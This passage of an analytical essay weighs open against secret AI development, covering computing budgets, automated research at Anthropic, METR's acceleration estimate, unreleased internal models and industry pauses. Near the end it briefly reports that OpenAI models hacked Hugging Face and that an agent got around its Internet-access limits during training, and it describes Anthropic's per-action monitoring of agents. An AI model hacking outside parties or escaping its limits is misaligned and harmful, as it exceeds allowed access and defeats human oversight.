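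Leaks probably don't explain most of these quick changes. Epoch AI notes that even a company that understood a rival's methods on the day of release would need a new training run, which might take three months. A model that takes the lead after seven weeks was probably well under way before the model it overtook came out. Leaks could still have shaped it earlier, and companies can refine an existing model much faster than train a new one. Fast Company Middle East reports that much of the progress now comes from such refinements after release.

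Similar computing budgets are a better explanation. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They estimated how much of each model's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning came from computing power, progress shared by the field, and its developer's own methods. For the best models, computing power accounted for 80 to 90%. Companies' secret methods also helped, but they mattered more for making small models efficient.

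The study may understate the value of secrets because it compares periods of nine months to a year. A method that one company keeps secret for four months before the others learn it looks mostly like shared progress. A big budget also doesn't guarantee the lead. PodRocket cites estimates that Google has about 25% of AI computing power, OpenAI and Meta 11% each, and Anthropic 6%. If computing power alone determined who led, Google would be far ahead, although it also needs much of its share for search, video and cloud customers.

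Parallel discovery fits the remaining evidence. The leading companies start from the same published designs, try to improve on the same tests, and employ people who used to work together. DeepSeek and Moonshot published similar methods on the same day. Some changes in the lead may also reflect only timing, since a company can hold a finished model until a rival makes an announcement. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each released a model that beat all earlier ones.

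Several companies probably get within reach of the lead because they have similar budgets, and stay there because they work in parallel. Leaks probably matter most when a company finds something really new, as OpenAI did with o1. These companies might have stayed fairly close even with fewer leaks, although Hanson expected leaks to be what kept competitors close together.

### Whether competition can replace sharing

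Competing companies repeat one another's work, but they may also try more approaches than a single group would. Suppose there are ten possible ways to solve a problem, only one works, and a team needs a year to test each. Five teams that share their plans can test five different methods in the first year, which gives them a 50% chance of success. If five closed companies each choose a method at random, there is a 41% chance that at least one picks the right method, so secrecy lowers the chance of success in the first year by only nine percentage points.

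In the second year, the open teams test the other five methods and are certain to succeed. Each closed company knows only about its own failure, so the chance that any of them has succeeded by the end of the year is 67%. Secrecy hinders research more over time because failures accumulate and companies keep repeating the ones they don't know about. Failures are also the findings that spread least. Rivals can learn what worked from a product or a distilled model, but only former employees are likely to tell them what didn't.

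Open research would do worse if all five teams read the same exciting paper and tested the same method, because their chance of success in the first year would be only 10%. Epoch AI suggests that companies with little computing power have more reason to try risky, unusual methods, and mentions two efficient techniques that DeepSeek developed. DeepSeek then published them, so richer companies could use them too. A field in which companies choose their own directions but share their results would get the benefits of both variety and openness.

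Rivalry therefore seems able to replace much of the sharing when several rich companies pursue roughly the same goal, but duplicating research is expensive. According to Epoch AI, MiniMax and Zhipu, two Chinese companies that can read DeepSeek's papers and use its models, still devote much more computing power to experiments than to their final training runs. So a company has to do a lot of its own research even with plenty of outside help.

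### What would happen to an isolated company

No leading AI company has ever relied only on its own findings, so nobody has measured how much doing so would slow a company down. Mertens and colleagues' results allow a rough guess. Over the period they studied, the computing used for the best model grew nearly 5,000-fold, or about 12 doublings. Shared progress had the same effect as another 7.5-fold increase, or about three doublings. A company that missed all the shared progress but increased its computing at the same rate would have gone through 12 doublings instead of 15, advancing at about four-fifths of the speed.

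However, the 5,000-fold growth is too high for the real frontier. The early leader in their data is a version of Meta's Llama, although OpenAI had already released GPT-4, which was stronger and took far more computing power to train. If the true growth was 50-fold, the isolated company would have advanced at about two-thirds of the speed. In practice, it would have made some of the shared findings itself, so it would have slowed down less. But if companies can't keep increasing their computing power so quickly, a larger share of progress will have to come from better methods, and isolation will slow a company down more.

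This guess also assumes the company already has the transformer and everything else known in 2022. If it could never again read a paper or hire from outside, it would probably do well for a year or two and then start to miss ideas it didn't know existed.

Companies could provide better evidence from their own records by listing the methods behind their latest models and where they first learned of each one. Such a list would come close to measuring the share of findings that leak, which strongly affected the growth model's results, but no company has published one. Outsiders can track how long each company stays ahead. If leads grew from weeks to many months while budgets stayed similar, findings would probably be spreading less. But if the best models stay unreleased, outsiders can't see who is ahead.

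## What changes when AI systems do the research inside a company

Until recently, a company that kept its work secret could have only as many researchers as it could hire. The case for open collaboration depends heavily on that limit, because far more people can join an open project than a company can employ. But if a company's AI can do research, the company can add researchers by running more copies of the model. According to The Decoder, Anthropic thinks it is on a path where companies of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000.

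Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that in August 2026 Anthropic already had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform. An agent is a program that uses a model, here Claude, to carry out a task in many steps. Raymond's fetchmail had about 800 contributors, though the comparison is loose because an agent may be doing something trivial. But a company can give its agents all its code and the records of its failed experiments without worrying that they will leave for a competitor.

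Open projects can also use agents, either by paying to use Claude or by running an open-weight model on their own computers. Automating research makes the number of volunteers matter less, and model quality and chip supply matter more. The leading companies are ahead on both, so automation favours them, but not simply because their development is closed.

### Whether copies can replace contributors

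Raymond thought a crowd was good at finding faults because its members knew different things, but copies of one model mostly know the same things. Suppose a research plan has a flaw that any one reviewer has a 5% chance of noticing. If 100 reviewers work independently, there is a 99% chance that at least one notices it. If all 100 are copies that miss exactly the same things, the chance is still 5%. In practice the chance falls in between, since a company can give the copies different instructions and information, or add a few models from other developers.

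Bostrom raised a similar worry about safety, that AI systems built from one template might all have the same flaw in their control mechanisms. He added that open development could make this more likely, because laboratories would reuse one another's code instead of inventing their own. Similarly, if a thousand volunteers all ask the same open-weight model what to try next, they may try few more research ideas than a single company would.

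Fifteen of the 25 researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected having ideas to be harder for AI. Two thought the real difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones. A doctoral student among them argued that models tend to learn what is typical in their data, while the most valuable ideas are exceptions. If he is right, running more copies of a model will mostly produce more ordinary ideas.

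A small experiment supports this. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. The experiment covered only two papers, and Anthropic has released stronger models since. Still, it suggests that in mid-2026 a company could automate much of the work of testing an idea but would need people to judge whether the result was good.

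### How much of the research AI does

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. At AL3, AI can do large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

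By this measure, Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none of the areas Anthropic measured had reached AL5. Anthropic has not claimed recursive self-improvement, its term for an AI that designs and develops its own successor entirely by itself. Its *When AI builds itself* says that "we are not there yet" and that getting there is not inevitable.

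Anthropic based the index on Slack messages and other internal records, and used its own models to make the ratings. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that having AI judge AI's work is risky and that there is no standard method other companies could use to produce comparable figures. If the ratings were too generous in August, they were probably also too generous in February, so the increase is easier to believe than the exact percentage.

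Claude's share of the work also doesn't measure how much faster research gets. If Claude did its 26% instantly and everything else took as long as before, the whole job would take 74% as long, so research would be only about 1.35 times as fast. Any larger gain would have to come from the work that Claude helps with but doesn't lead. People can also slow down the rest of the work. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude produces so much code that human review of it has become a bottleneck.

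OpenAI made a similar claim in September, when it said in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined tasks a skilled researcher would need a few days to finish. People still set the priorities, and according to Help Net Security they had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. OpenAI hopes to progress from an intern to an AI researcher by March 2028.

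### How much faster Anthropic has become

Public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up its own development, as Anthropic points out, so the evidence has to come from inside the companies. The best evidence so far is a report by METR, which worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and interviewed about 15 of its staff. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the old pace, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

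The estimate relies mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this acceleration. It thought AI was causing most of the current acceleration, but that other causes had probably contributed a lot in late 2025.

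The exact number is open to doubt. The index favours tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison.

The measured pace of progress also depends on the index. According to Todd in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Claude Mythos represented about six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's index, while outside estimates on Epoch's index put it on the existing trend. His best guess is that the results differ because Anthropic's index has more programming and agent tasks. He would still give Anthropic's index more weight here, because those are the skills a feedback loop is most likely to need.

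Some of the acceleration may also predate research automation. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, but attributed it to reasoning models.

Anthropic's staff reported much larger gains than METR did. In informal polls in October, users of the company's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, twice the figure they had given an earlier model a few months before. METR treated this as very weak evidence. In a May review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised the company's use of a staff survey, partly because of its sample size and how it framed its questions.

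Even if the answers were accurate, it would be unclear how much the company speeds up when its employees work faster. Earlier in the year, when Anthropic's staff were reporting a fourfold gain, the company estimated that it would need a gain roughly ten times larger to double its pace. Redwood Research disagreed in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, guessing that employees working about five times as fast would be enough. Taken literally, the October poll paired a twelvefold gain with a doubled pace, which is closer to Redwood's guess than to Anthropic's estimate, but the poll is too unreliable to decide between them.

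Anthropic had also been more cautious about its overall pace. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that in September Anthropic still saw no sustained doubling, although it put the speed-up at 1.5 or more in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR thought Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

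METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that explaining exactly what caused the speed-up would reveal commercially sensitive information and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster.

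If McCandlish is right, Anthropic has methods that its rivals lack and could use, and secrecy is slowing the rest of the field. But a company about to sell shares to the public has a reason to suggest it owns valuable secrets.

### Whether the acceleration can sustain itself

A company can double its pace without starting a loop that keeps speeding up. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calls an acceleration self-sustaining if it would continue without growth in outside inputs such as staff and computing power. This is another form of the runaway condition in the growth model.

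Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a self-sustaining acceleration would require each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Using reports of how much AI helps engineers, they put the actual gain at about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. Over ten points, research would become about 2.4 times as productive at 9% per point and about four times as productive at 15%. They call this a rough calculation. They also say the gain per point has been rising, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

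This result is compatible with METR's. Anthropic's computing power kept growing throughout the period, and METR ruled out only that this growth had sped up. If Anthropic's stock of chips had stayed fixed, the doubled pace might have faded. Cunningham, who works at METR, published the paper seven weeks before METR's report, so the 9% does not reflect what METR learned at Anthropic.

The acceleration might also be narrow. AI could become much better at improving algorithms, where a computer can check the result, without becoming much better at other work. Or it could speed up only some parts of building a model. Suppose training involves two processes that cost the same, and AI can improve only one. Even if that process became free, the total cost would fall only by half. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce "growth spurts", which could look like the start of an explosion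 until AI has used up the improvements it can make.

Companies could greatly improve these estimates by publishing how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI researchers. No data are available on how much computing power companies use to run AI researchers. We can therefore estimate the strength of the feedback loop only roughly, and not well enough to say whether it will fade or accelerate.

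### Computing power as a limit

An AI system that does research needs chips to run on and more chips to test its ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and 10% for the final training of its models. If a company doubles the number of these systems without buying more chips, it has to take computing power from experiments or from customers.

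The supply of computing power is already tight. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a May 2026 finding that demand for the text AI models process and produce seems to be growing much faster than the capacity to run the models. In 11 of Field and colleagues' interviews, researchers named computing power as a possible limit on automating AI research. Some saw this as an engineering problem that companies could solve by building more, and others saw it as a physical barrier to explosive growth.

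METR was less worried and found no evidence that a shortage of computing power, data or new algorithms would prevent further progress at Anthropic over the next 12 months. But METR changed its view of these limits several times as it received more information, and it said it was not confident in its conclusion. Anthropic removed the supporting analysis from the public report.

A shortage of chips makes it harder for a company to multiply its AI researchers, but it doesn't give open projects their old advantage back, because volunteers' ideas also need chips for testing. Human contributors can, however, think without using any chips. If experiments are the scarce resource, a few people who are good at choosing which ones to run could contribute more than thousands of agents, and some of those people will be outside the company. The company would have to tell those outsiders enough about its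 work for their advice to be useful.

### Models that stay inside the company

A company whose best model can do research may prefer not to sell it. Of the 20 people who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer, half expected this, and only four expected companies to offer such models to the public. The other six gave mixed answers, including three who thought it would vary by company. In a broader count, 17 of all 25 people expected models with advanced programming or research abilities to be increasingly reserved for companies or governments.

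The most common reason for keeping a model internal, which came up in 12 interviews, was that releasing it would help competitors. Another was cost, since one former company researcher suggested that $100,000 of computing might do work worth $1 million in researchers' salaries, in which case selling that computing to customers would often be a waste.

On the other hand, in ten interviews people mentioned companies' need for money. A start-up founder said that "holding a model back is expensive", because companies have to show investors growing revenue. In seven, people thought a government might intervene, and one company researcher expected the FBI to raid a laboratory that kept such a model to itself. In three, people doubted that a company could protect its advantage at all, since staff change jobs, spies steal secrets and rivals make the same discoveries.

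One doctoral student pointed out that a company can keep its best model private and use it to train the weaker models it sells. Competitors can then distil only the weaker models.

These interviews are from 2025, and the researchers used Claude to sort the answers into categories. But by late 2026, Anthropic was doing something similar. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express reports that METR learned of three unreleased models, which had finished training in July, August–September and September–October. When METR published its report on 5 November, the oldest had been inside the company for at least three months. Anthropic's researchers could use the new models in the meantime, though the delay alone does not show that Anthropic was holding the oldest one back to keep an advantage. OpenAI also spent six months testing and improving GPT-4 before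 releasing it.

METR estimated a speed-up of 1.9, higher than the 1.7 in Anthropic's documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5, largely because METR included unreleased models. Those models also made it much harder to believe that the pace had changed only once, with a jump at Mythos. According to thezvi, one could argue that from the public models alone.

A company whose AI systems do its research can pull far ahead of open developers while the gap between released models stays the same. Suppose its internal models start four months ahead of open models, then advance by two years of ordinary progress every year while open models advance by one. The company releases new models only fast enough to stay four months ahead of the open ones. After a year, the gap between released models is still four months, but the company's best internal model is ahead by 16 months of ordinary progress. Open developers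 also have to do their research with weaker AI.

This works only if no competitor offers customers something better, which is unlikely while several companies are so close together. And a three-month gap between internal and public models is still far short of 16 months.

### What slows closed companies down

Companies also spend time and computing power on keeping the AI systems that do their research under control. At Anthropic, an automatic monitor checks every action an agent takes before it goes ahead, usually within seconds. In one week in July 2026, about 6% of the computing power for AI research and development went to safety work. These measures take away little compared with what a doubling of the pace adds, and much less than stopping training altogether would.

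Bostrom argued that openness removes the option of pausing, because if everyone has the same algorithms, more developers will be close to the front and a leader that stops will be overtaken. He gave the example of a safety mechanism that takes six months to build and can only be added once the rest of the AI is finished. In a tight race, the team that builds it may lose the lead to a less careful one. The same could happen to a team whose safety measure makes its AI run a hundred times slower.

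An agreement to stop is also harder to reach with more developers. If each developer independently has a 90% chance of joining a pause, the chance that all of them join is 59% with five developers and 12% with twenty.

Bostrom was writing about safety, but his argument also applies to speed. Even if secrecy doesn't make companies less efficient, closed development could reach a singularity later than open development because a few closed companies can stop.

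In 2026 companies stopped some of their work. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused part of its training after finding that its models had hacked the start-up Hugging Face. OpenAI announced a broader pause in September, after an agent got around the limits on its Internet access during training. Later that month Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved a model it had planned to release in October. Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks and halted cybersecurity tests by outside groups.

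There is no sign that these pauses let rivals catch up. Anthropic finished training its three unreleased models in the same months and was still improving at about twice its old pace. Open-weight models were still months behind in cybersecurity in October. But most of the pauses covered only part of a company's work, and a few weeks would hardly show up in a lag measured in months. OpenAI and Anthropic also paused at around the same time, so neither had long to gain on the other. No leader has yet stopped for six months while everyone else carried on, as in Bostrom's case.

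A company that withholds a finished model can continue its research and use the model for its own work, so withholding slows the public and its rivals more than the company. The company also slows itself if it stops using the model internally. In September, OpenAI announced that it was suspending most internal uses of its most capable models that involved tools.

Anthropic says that a pause by one company alone would only change who leads. It wants a system that would let companies in several countries slow down together and check that the others were doing so. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace in September, while METR was studying how much the company had sped up. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, but Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Trump did not.

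A few closed companies could agree to slow down more easily than thousands of open developers could, but their compliance would be harder to check. METR needed 11 weeks of access to Anthropic's data to estimate that one company's pace, and still couldn't say whether it had sped up by a factor nearer to 1.3 or 3. Anthropic plans to let evaluators work inside the company with access comparable to its employees'. Unless other companies do the same, a company that paused would have little way of knowing whether its rivals had paused too.
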